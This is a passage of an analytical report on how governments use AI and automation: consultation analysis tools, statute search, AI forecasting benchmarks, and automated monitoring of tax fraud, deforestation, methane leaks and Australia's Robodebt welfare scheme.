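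The law may also limit how much reading officials can hand over to AI. English courts expect a government to consider consultation responses conscientiously, and DSIT lists the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered" among the unresolved concerns about Consult. The government nevertheless announced in May 2025 that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response. The public may not mind, since the Incubator found strong support for Consult in 18 discussion sessions with 144 people, organised with the innovation charity Nesta, though partly because people still checked its work.

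### Why most departments still can't use it

Consult supported 38 live consultations in ten departments between its first live test in February 2025 and late 2026. At 500 consultations a year, that is roughly one in twenty of those held over the period. The UK government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to more testing. Its *Consult* (2026) page, published in July, invites officials to join a waiting list because demand exceeds capacity.

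OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so most departments will have taken more than two and a half years to adopt this fairly simple use of AI. The Incubator has chosen to test Consult on a small number of live consultations first, and each new department has to sign an agreement and complete its own data protection assessment. Reluctance among officials doesn't seem to be the cause, since they are queuing for the tool. Some of this delay is worthwhile, because the tests exposed the problem with "Other", and by the DWP consultation reviewers were marking only 4.5% of answers as outside the list of themes.

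The Incubator's chatbot, Redbox, summarised documents and drafted briefing notes, and at its peak 5,330 officials used it. The team stopped developing it in 2025 because technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot, inside software that departments already used. The engineers released the code and moved on to other tools. For general office work, buying a product may shorten the adoption lag faster than building one. Buying also takes the government closer to the dependence that Dickens worried about. Building a tool doesn't remove that dependence either, since Consult ran on an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft.

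### Finding obsolete duties in the law

Legal codes present a similar reading problem. A legislature that orders an agency to write an annual report rarely remembers to cancel the order, so the duty can remain after nobody wants the report. Finding these duties by hand means reading the whole code. A keyword search for "report" returns many passages that don't require one and misses some duties that are worded differently.

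RegLab, a Stanford University laboratory that works with government agencies, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find every provision in a legal code that fits a description, such as a duty to submit a report. STARA divides the code into provisions and adds the headings and definitions needed to understand each one. A language model then decides whether each provision fits the description. An ordinary legal chatbot retrieves a few relevant passages and answers from those, so it is unsuitable for someone who needs a complete list.

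The Stanford researchers tested STARA against existing lists compiled by people, and some of its apparent mistakes turned out to be provisions that those lists had missed. Unlike anchoring, an incomplete human list makes a tool that finds more look less accurate than it is, until somebody checks the extra results. These results are easier to check than consultation themes, because a lawyer can usually tell from reading a provision whether it requires a report, while two officials can reasonably disagree about the theme of a complaint.

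San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used the system on the city's municipal code in 2025. It found several hundred reporting duties, and he proposed dropping or cutting back more than a third of them. Lawyers still had to judge which reports were useless, and the Board of Supervisors had to vote on the changes. A report that looks obsolete may be the only way for a legislator or journalist to find out what a department is doing, so a mistaken repeal would save staff time but reduce accountability.

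STARA illustrates the weak form of the optimistic claim. The city probably always had the legal skill to do this search but never spent the hours on it. STARA made the job practical by reducing the hours of reading required. Because the search happens once and a lawyer checks the results, slow adoption does little harm.

Tools like this also let outsiders check a government's work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes an Estonian who used a home-made AI tool to find an error in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then suggested that parliament use AI to check bills. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts to delay a bill by flooding it with amendments.

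### Invented sources

Language models also make things up, and some of these fabrications have reached official reports. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a review, worth about A$440,000, of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that didn't exist. Deloitte's corrected version removed them, along with an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that the firm's staff had used a language model. The department that commissioned the review said the recommendations hadn't changed.

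The same year, journalists at the American news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. It didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, though some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software produces.

Consult is less exposed to this failure because the model chooses from a fixed list of themes. It can put a response under the wrong theme, but an official reading the response can see the mistake. STARA's results are similarly easy to check, since each one points to a provision in the code. A drafted report is harder to check because a reader has to look up a reference to find out that it is false. Looking up references takes little effort, and a department could require it before paying a consultant. Neither government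 caught the errors before publication, so poor checking was as much to blame as AI.

If removing the false evidence did not affect the report's recommendations, as the Australian department said in its defence, that evidence may have had little to do with them.

### Submissions that no citizen wrote

Language models have made consultation responses easier to write as well as easier to read. The roofing-permit post describes a similar worry about a flood of applications, but a permit office can at least inspect the roof, a kind of check that officials reading consultation responses don't have.

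In 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping and received almost 120,000 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care classed 77% of them as fraudulent submissions by bots and left them out of its analysis, according to a later study reported in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Almost all of the fake responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The study's researchers believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

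About 92,000 responses were therefore fake, leaving fewer than 28,000. If officials had counted every response, roughly three-quarters would have opposed the restrictions even if every genuine respondent had supported them. None of Consult's six steps checks who sent a response, so a similar tool would have quickly sorted the fakes into themes and ranked their arguments at the top. Makinson and colleagues call theme rankings the key driver of policy recommendations. If they are right, the lack of such a check is a serious weakness.

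The department did notice, but bots are likely to become harder to catch. Thousands of near-identical messages are easy to spot, but a current model can give each one its own wording, personal story and spelling mistakes. Real people can also send large numbers of similar responses. The campaigns that supplied 96% of the Water Commission's responses encouraged people to take part, in some cases by giving them a template. Software can't decide how much weight those responses deserve.

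One defence is to give less weight to the number of responses. A consultation isn't a vote, and an official looking for an argument or fact the department has missed needs to see it only once, whoever sent it. Consult could help find these if it got better at spotting unusual answers, which was the task it did worst on in Scotland. The weakness is that politicians care how many people object, and campaigners know this.

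Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious solution is to limit each citizen to one response. That would stop most bots, but the government would have to verify who everyone was. A disabled person might then hesitate to criticise the department that pays their benefits.

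## AI forecasters and whether governments use forecasts

Shulman's pandemic advisers would have to predict events, which is harder than sorting consultation responses into themes. But forecasts are easier to score, because people can usually agree afterwards on whether an event happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

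(p − o)²,

and the forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. If the forecaster says 0.8 and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.64, so confident mistakes are expensive.

This formula rewards people for saying what they believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores, on average,

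q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when p equals q, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

### Where AI forecasters stand

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, a small group of people with outstanding forecasting records. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

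AI appears to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Market questions test judgement better than data questions because they often concern one-off events, whereas data questions suit a machine that can look up thousands of past values.

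Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later ones, and it says the estimate grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same criticism more forcefully in *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious interest, but the criticism is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

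Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters can see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On market questions, copying the price they were given would have outscored 442 of them, and none beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Many of the questions that ministries care about have no market price to copy.

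On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

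The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus's other contest, FutureEval, is a tougher test because it sets the best bots against ten "Pros" that Metaculus chose. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for each season. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
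|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. They still haven't passed the best human forecasters, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, which now looks cautious.

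### How a leading system works

The investment firm Bridgewater has published an unusually full description of its system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe four steps.

1. Several copies of a language model research the question separately. Each chooses its own news searches and uses what it finds to decide what to look up next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
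3. A supervisor model reads all the reasoning, looks for disagreements, and runs more searches to settle them, for example by checking how often similar events have happened. It then produces a single probability.
4. A formula adjusts that probability to correct the models' habit of hedging.

The copies are necessary because a single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical rate. Averaging several runs removes much of this error, and Alur and colleagues found that the average is hard to beat. A model asked to read and combine the forecasts did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better because it was set up to check disputed facts.

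The last step is calibration. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5, perhaps because their training rewards caution. Platt scaling, the method that Bridgewater uses, moves them away from 0.5 using a curve fitted to past results. A simple version squares the odds. A forecast of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or about 0.94, while 0.5 stays the same. The change improves the expected Brier score only if events that the system rates at 0.8 happen more than about 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 80% of the time, the original forecast was right and the correction makes it worse.

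On ForecastBench, the finished system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it did slightly worse than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the price beat the price alone, so the AI added information that traders had missed. The firm ran these tests on its own product, but some of the evidence comes from live markets, where nobody could have known the answers.

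Speed and price may matter more to governments than a small gain in accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a superforecaster prediction costs more than $10,000 and takes a week. The startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen says its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel.

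### Keeping the answers out

A model isn't forecasting if it has already seen the result, whether in its training data or through a search that returns a later article. The cleanest protection is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do. FutureEval also hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The disadvantage of asking about future events is that results can take months, which is too long for a researcher comparing ten versions of a system.

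The alternative is a backtest, which uses questions that have already been settled. Researchers choose a model whose training data ends before the question's date and filter later information out of its searches. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that removes search results containing the answer or information from after the cutoff. Checking a page's date isn't enough, because the publisher may have updated the page since. Metaculus staff write in *AI forecasting in 2026* that they distrust claims, based on backtests, that AI matches superforecasters, partly because many of these studies report leaks.

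Shulman, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, proposed training forecasting models on past data. In the basic version, the trainer gives the model only what people knew at a certain date, asks it to predict what came next, corrects it and moves the date forward. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they remember. Startups already do something similar with bots, giving them a snapshot of old data, changing their instructions and checking whether their forecasts improve.

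Leaks would spoil this training as well as the tests, because the model would learn to look for hints of the answer. The approach also works best where there are many past examples, as Shulman conceded about recessions. There have been thousands of elections and price movements, but few pandemics or financial crises.

### What the tests leave out

Most test questions have answers within months (the Cup's horizon is about four), but many government decisions concern years or decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to put the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040 at 7%. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for 14 years. Evidence about people's long-range forecasts is thin too. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity in 2022, but by mid-2025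 the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 short-term questions, on which superforecasters and subject experts did equally well.

The Brier score also barely penalizes underestimating rare risks. If the chance of a pandemic this year is 1% and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but by the formula above it worsens the expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A system could therefore rank first in every table while badly underestimating the risk of the disasters that governments most need to prepare for.

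Another gap is the choice of question. Alur and colleagues point out that some questions don't matter to policy, such as those about chess players' ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in a Metaculus series. ForecastBench also uses only yes/no questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that most of the company's clients want probabilities for a range of outcomes, and the reasons behind them.

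Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI itself, which governments now need to understand. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The misses might be one large error repeated, since AI's abilities tend to improve together. They might also mean that the usual method of starting from past rates fails when the rate is changing.

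### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Ministers usually need to know what will happen if the government adopts a policy, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. AI may be weaker at these conditional forecasts. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before the *Agenda* post, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were working on a new test.

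Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Imagine, with invented figures, a city where half of all years are bad for burglary. In a bad year there are 1,000 burglaries, or 800 if the city hires extra police. In a good year there are 200, or 160 with extra police. The city hires in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. A perfect forecaster would then expect

- 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 160 = 672 burglaries if the city hires, and
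- 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 360 if it doesn't.

Both forecasts are correct, but a mayor who compared them would wrongly conclude that hiring police causes burglaries, when it actually cuts burglaries by a fifth in every kind of year. The mayor needs a causal forecast, which compares hiring and not hiring in the same circumstances.

One remedy is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people, but an AI could forecast them all for more money. At least one company tries something like this, but the method works only if the list includes the factors that matter. It is also hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the other choice. To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a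 saved position, change one decision and play on. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to government, where the rules aren't fixed.

### Do governments act on forecasts?

American intelligence agencies have the longest record with human forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015 their research-funding body, IARPA, paid university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The project called its best forecasters superforecasters, and the company Good Judgment grew out of it. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

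The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30% is shaky. It comes from comparing the Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts with a prediction market in which analysts traded. The two pooled individual opinions differently, so some of the advantage may have come from the pooling method.

The analysts' prediction market ran on a classified network for about a decade. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that its forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from the agencies' written reports on the same questions. The agencies still closed it around 2020. By most accounts, its forecasts never became a regular part of the assessments policymakers read, and analysts had little to gain from taking part.

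Britain opened a similar site for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, or about eight each. Participation was wide, but these figures don't show whether any minister read the results, and little about the forecasts' accuracy is public. British intelligence assessments express probability in words from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. If a "likely" event happens, the Brier score is about 0.20 for a probability of 55% and 0.06 for 75%, so nobody can score the assessment precisely.

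There is little public evidence that governments use AI forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that Mantic, a British startup, has worked for the British government, but not what the work was. In the same article, Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds are the fastest buyers because they can move quickly when they see a chance to make money. Ministries get no comparable reward, and officials who ignore a good forecast may never learn the consequences.

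Cheap AI could remove much of the labour that forecasting requires. The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting* attributes the slow spread of forecasting partly to this labour, which makes it hard to produce forecasts that fit a decision-maker's situation. An official could now get an answer, reword the question and ask again in the same morning. Forecasts would then be more relevant as well as cheaper, which is probably the strongest reason to expect governments to use them more than they used the old programmes.

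Forecasters don't necessarily have any influence over decisions. The consultant Amy Webb surveyed 1,040 organisations, not governments in particular, about their "foresight" teams, which study possible futures. WAM's *Strategic Foresight Benchmark launched at Dubai Future Week* (2026) reports that seven in ten of the most advanced teams had no part in long-term strategy or budget planning. Among teams that reported to the chief executive or the board, 41% were central to strategy, against 22% of the others. But teams may report to the top because they are already important, so the survey can't show that moving a team would increase its influence.

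The closed American prediction market was more accurate than the reports it competed with, but the agencies kept the reports. This is the best reason to think that even accurate AI forecasts are likely to go unused unless someone connects them to a decision.

A forecast changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold at which the official would act. Suppose flood defences cost £1 million and would prevent £10 million of damage, so they are worth building if the chance of a flood is above 10%. Raising the forecast from 8% to 12% reverses the decision, while raising it from 50% to 80% doesn't affect it, though the second change would greatly improve the Brier score if the flood came. Some humanitarian agencies already agree on a threshold in advance and release money when a flood forecast passes it, so nobody has to argue for acting while the river is still low. This works for floods because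 they recur and the agencies can check forecasts against many past floods. A government facing a new kind of emergency would have to choose its threshold without that record.

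## Automated monitoring in tax, forests and welfare

Forecasts often go unused because nobody has tied them to a decision. Monitoring should have an advantage, since the agency that looks for tax fraud or illegal clearing usually has the power to punish it, but the results have been mixed. A tax department in India had an accurate list of fake firms, but researchers couldn't detect any increase in enforcement. Brazil used satellite alerts to send officers to illegal clearings in the Amazon, and the forest shrank more slowly. Australia told hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients that they owed money, based on a calculation that couldn't show they did, and collected much of the money.

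### Fake firms that were hard to shut down

A value added tax charges a firm on its sales and gives it credit for the tax it has paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 10% and a shop sells ₹1,000,000 of goods after buying ₹600,000 of supplies. It owes ₹100,000 less ₹60,000, or ₹40,000. If it also claims a fake invoice for ₹300,000 of supplies, its bill drops to ₹10,000. The fake supplier exists only on paper, and it can avoid tax by reporting fake purchases that nearly equal its sales.

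*Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites media reports that fake firms used to evade the tax cost Delhi about $300 million a year. An inspector can expose a fake firm by visiting its registered address, but the tax department has too few inspectors to visit every firm. A model that picks out the firms most likely to be fake should help inspectors expose more of them with the same number of visits.

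*Who's bogus?* (2018) describes the team's first model for Delhi, a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their votes. Training it was awkward because the department's records identified only the fakes it had caught. The other firms were a mixture of honest businesses and undetected fakes. A model trained to treat them all as honest learns to classify well-hidden fakes as honest. STARA's testers had a similar problem because the lists of reporting duties they compared its results with were incomplete.

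Mittal explains on his website that the researchers estimated the model's value by rolling the data back to an earlier date and calculating how much revenue the state would have saved by catching the fake firms then. A simulation like this requires assuming that the state loses no more money to a firm once the model has found it.

A later field study tested that assumption. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used its predictions to choose firms for inspection. The model was accurate both on past data and in the field. The researchers compared the inspected firms with a randomly selected group that they had kept off the inspection list. Inspections produced no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax, though they may have had an effect that was too small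 or too erratic for the study to detect.

One of the two reasons Barwahwala and colleagues give is selection bias. This probably happens when a model trained on past catches finds the kind of firm the department would have struck off anyway, perhaps because the firm stops filing returns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flags 200 firms, all of them fake. Inspectors visit 100, chosen at random, and the department cancels 70 of those registrations within a year. If it also cancels 67 of the 100 that nobody visited, the model was right every time but the inspections led to only three extra cancellations.

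The other reason is friction between the model and the department's existing systems, which is consistent with Bullock and colleagues' point that a follow-up process was missing. Delay is costly because a fake firm can keep issuing invoices until somebody cancels its registration.

Even a prompt cancellation may recover little, because a company that exists only on paper rarely has anything to seize. Ecuador pursued the customers of such companies instead. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2022), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, found that fake transactions bunched at round numbers, at the end of the tax year and just below the thresholds above which payments must go through the financial system. They were common among large firms and firms with rich owners, who could afford to pay. When the authorities pursued these customers, they recovered a substantial amount of tax. Ecuador and India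 differ in many other ways, so the same approach might not have rescued the Indian project, but the comparison suggests that choosing whom to pursue can matter as much as detecting the fraud.

*Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, from the research network the International Centre for Tax and Development, described the key challenge as finding fake firms regularly, cheaply and reliably. The model seems to have met much of that challenge without solving the department's problem. An earlier study of Delhi by Mittal and Mahajan may explain why. It found suggestive evidence that better information raises more tax when enforcement is also strong.

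### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil's environmental police agency, Ibama, once relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline to find illegal clearing in a forest of about 4 million square kilometres. Officers often arrived after the offenders had gone. Brazilian law lets officers seize or destroy tractors they find at a clearing, but offenders rarely leave them behind. Officers could still issue fines, but few offenders pay them.

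In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compared satellite images of the same place on different dates and issued alerts with map coordinates where forest had disappeared. Its first sensor passed over the whole Amazon every day, but each pixel covered about six hectares. DETER was only partly automatic. Software prepared the images, specialists at INPE, the national space research institute, interpreted them, and Ibama's officers visited the sites. INPE grouped the alerts into fortnightly maps until 2011, when it began to process images every weekday.

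The officers' effect is hard to measure because they go where people are clearing forest. Places with many fines often have heavy forest loss, so a simple comparison makes enforcement look useless. When Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) made that comparison in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, they got an estimate of almost exactly zero. To find the real effect, they needed something that kept officers away from a place without changing how much people there wanted to clear.

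Assunção and colleagues used cloud cover to estimate how enforcement affected deforestation. DETER's sensor couldn't see through clouds, so a cloudy municipality got fewer alerts and fewer visits, even if people were cutting down just as much forest. The researchers first estimated how much cloud reduced enforcement in 521 municipalities between 2006 and 2016, using the number of deforestation fines as a measure of officers' presence. They then checked whether the municipalities hidden by cloud lost more forest the following year. This is an instrumental variable method, with cloud as the instrument.

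The method fails if clouds affect clearing in some other way, such as by bringing rain, so Assunção and colleagues controlled for rainfall, temperature and crop prices, and compared each municipality with itself in other years. They took forest losses from PRODES, a separate annual survey that uses sharper images from the dry season. They also checked that clouds in later years didn't predict clearing in earlier ones. Cloudy years mostly had no effect on the next year's clearing before DETER existed, but more clearing followed them once it started.

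An extra 10 percentage points of cloud cover cut the number of fines by 5.6%. Assunção and colleagues estimate that increasing enforcement by half reduced clearing the following year by 25%, but the standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly 2% to 50%. Cloud cover is also only just a strong enough predictor of fines. A common rule of thumb is that the test statistic should be at least 10. It was 10.1 in the main analysis and below 10 in five of seven further checks.

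Their simulations of a Brazil with less enforcement produce much larger numbers.

| Scenario, 2007–2016 | Forest cleared (km²) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 69,500 |
| Fines stay at their level before DETER | 279,000 |
| No monitoring or enforcement | 338,000 |

These totals are probably too high. The last one, 33,800 square kilometres a year, is more than the Amazon lost in the worst year INPE has recorded, about 29,000 in 1995. The simulation applies an effect measured from modest changes in cloud cover to a far larger change in policy.

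Even so, the policy looks cheap. The two agencies' entire budgets came to $6.85 billion over the period, or $0.69 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions that Assunção and colleagues estimate enforcement prevented. If enforcement saved only a quarter as much forest, the cost would still be under $3 a tonne, while many carbon-pricing schemes charge more than $10.

The study can't show whether enforcement worked by frightening people or by destroying their equipment. Enforcement may have had wider benefits. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used the same cloud method and found that DETER also reduced homicides in the region.

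### The same satellites under a different president

Brazil also shows that alerts achieve little when the government is reluctant to act on them. Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and soon called INPE's deforestation figures false. That August his government dismissed the institute's director, Ricardo Galvão. INPE kept publishing its alerts, but Ibama issued fewer fines, and a new rule sent them to conciliation hearings, most of which didn't take place. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had been president when DETER began, returned to office in January 2023 and revived the plan against deforestation and the field operations.

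| Year to July | Forest cleared, INPE's annual survey (km²) |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 |
| 2012 | 4,600 |
| 2018 | 7,500 |
| 2021 | 13,000 |
| 2025 | 5,800 |

Clearing rose by 73% between 2018 and 2021 and then fell by more than half. This is weaker evidence than the cloud study, because clearing had been rising since 2012 and also depends on beef and soy prices and on whether land grabbers expect a later government to legalise their claims. But worse detection can't explain the increase, because the satellites were better by then than in DETER's early years.

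Climate Policy Initiative's *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* (2019), a brief that draws on the work of Assunção and colleagues, had warned that halving the budget for monitoring and enforcement, as the government first proposed for 2020, could increase deforestation by an estimated 45%. Because INPE's figures stayed public, journalists and foreign governments could see what was happening and press Brazil to change course. This made the government more accountable but did not return enforcement officers to the forest.

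### AI that finds methane leaks

Newer AI can detect things that DETER's first sensor couldn't, such as methane. The gas is invisible, so an oil or gas well can leak for years before anyone notices. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a Methane Alert and Response System that warns governments and companies about large leaks. One of its tools, MARS-S2L, is a neural network that searches satellite images for methane plumes. Its developers reported in 2024 that it scored about three times as high as a leading earlier method on average precision, a measure that rewards finding plumes without raising false alarms. In six months of real use it made 457 detections in 22 countries, and 62 of them had led to formal notifications by the time the results were published.

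UNEP can't fine the owner of a leaking well. In October 2025 it reported that the response rate to its alerts had risen from 1% to 12% in a year, so most alerts still went unanswered. A response also doesn't necessarily mean a repair. When someone does act, the benefit can be large. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair in 2024 of a well that had been leaking since at least 1999. The neural network made that leak easier to prove, but the repair depended on the Algerian authorities and the company that ran the well.

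### Robodebt

Australia readily acted on the results of its automated welfare checks. In 2015 the Department of Human Services piloted a scheme to find overpaid benefits, popularly known as "Robodebt", and rolled it out widely in 2016. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. It matched two government databases and did some arithmetic.

Australian working-age benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for a whole year or a long period of employment. Officials had previously investigated when these records didn't match what the recipient had reported, often by asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients asking them to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their case, the system spread their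 earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then has no work for the next 13. They earn A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over the 26 fortnights. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person claims only while out of work.

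| | Earnings per fortnight while out of work | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$200 | A$2,600 |

The person correctly received A$7,800, but the system calculates that they owe A$5,200. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but people who need unemployment benefits for part of a year almost by definition have pay that changes.

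A more capable AI model given the same data couldn't have fixed this, because an annual total doesn't show when the person earned the money. AI might have helped by reading old payslips and bank statements, but only if someone had first decided that the department needed that evidence. Australian employers now report wages each payday, which solves the problem better than any model could.

Automation meant the mistake could affect far more people. The department had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year, and Robodebt raised that to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

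In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful because averaged income was not proper evidence that she owed anything. It stopped relying on averaging alone and later agreed to refund the money. A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme crude and cruel, and neither fair nor legal. She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but that the proposal taken to cabinet left this out. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The commission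 also heard evidence from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. By 2017 tribunal members were ruling that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those decisions in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the method stayed in use for everyone else. Many people never appealed because they assumed the government had calculated their debts correctly.

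### Where monitoring adds capacity

The cases fit a simple formula. Let n be the number of flags a system raises, a the share that the government acts on, and q the share of those that are right. Acting on a correct flag gains g, and acting on a wrong one does harm h, unless an appeal reverses it, which happens with probability r. The net benefit is

n × a × [qg − (1 − q)(1 − r)h].

Suppose, with invented values, that a system raises 1,000 flags, the government acts on 10% of them, and 90% of those are right. Let g be 1, h be 3, and r be zero because nobody can appeal. The net benefit is 100 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 60. A perfect detector would raise this to 100, but acting on half the flags at the original 90% accuracy would raise it to 300. A department in the Indian one's position should therefore fix its follow-up before improving its model.

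If only half the flags are right, each action does a net harm of 1 on average, so acting on more flags makes things worse. An appeal process that reverses 80% of the mistakes changes this to an average gain of 0.2. The formula still understates the harm, because people who win an appeal may have spent months worrying about a debt they never owed.

| Case | Was the detection right? | Did anyone act? | Result |
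|---|---|---|---|
| Fake firms in India | Yes | Slowly and inconsistently | No significant rise in cancellations or recovered tax |
| DETER, 2006–2016 | Yes, except under cloud | Yes | Half as much enforcement again cut clearing by about 25% |
| DETER, 2019–2022 | Yes | Much less than before | Clearing rose to a peak in 2021 |
| Methane alerts, 2025 | Mostly | Recipients answered 12% of alerts | Some repairs |
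| Robodebt | No | Yes, on a huge scale | Unlawful debts, refunds and compensation |

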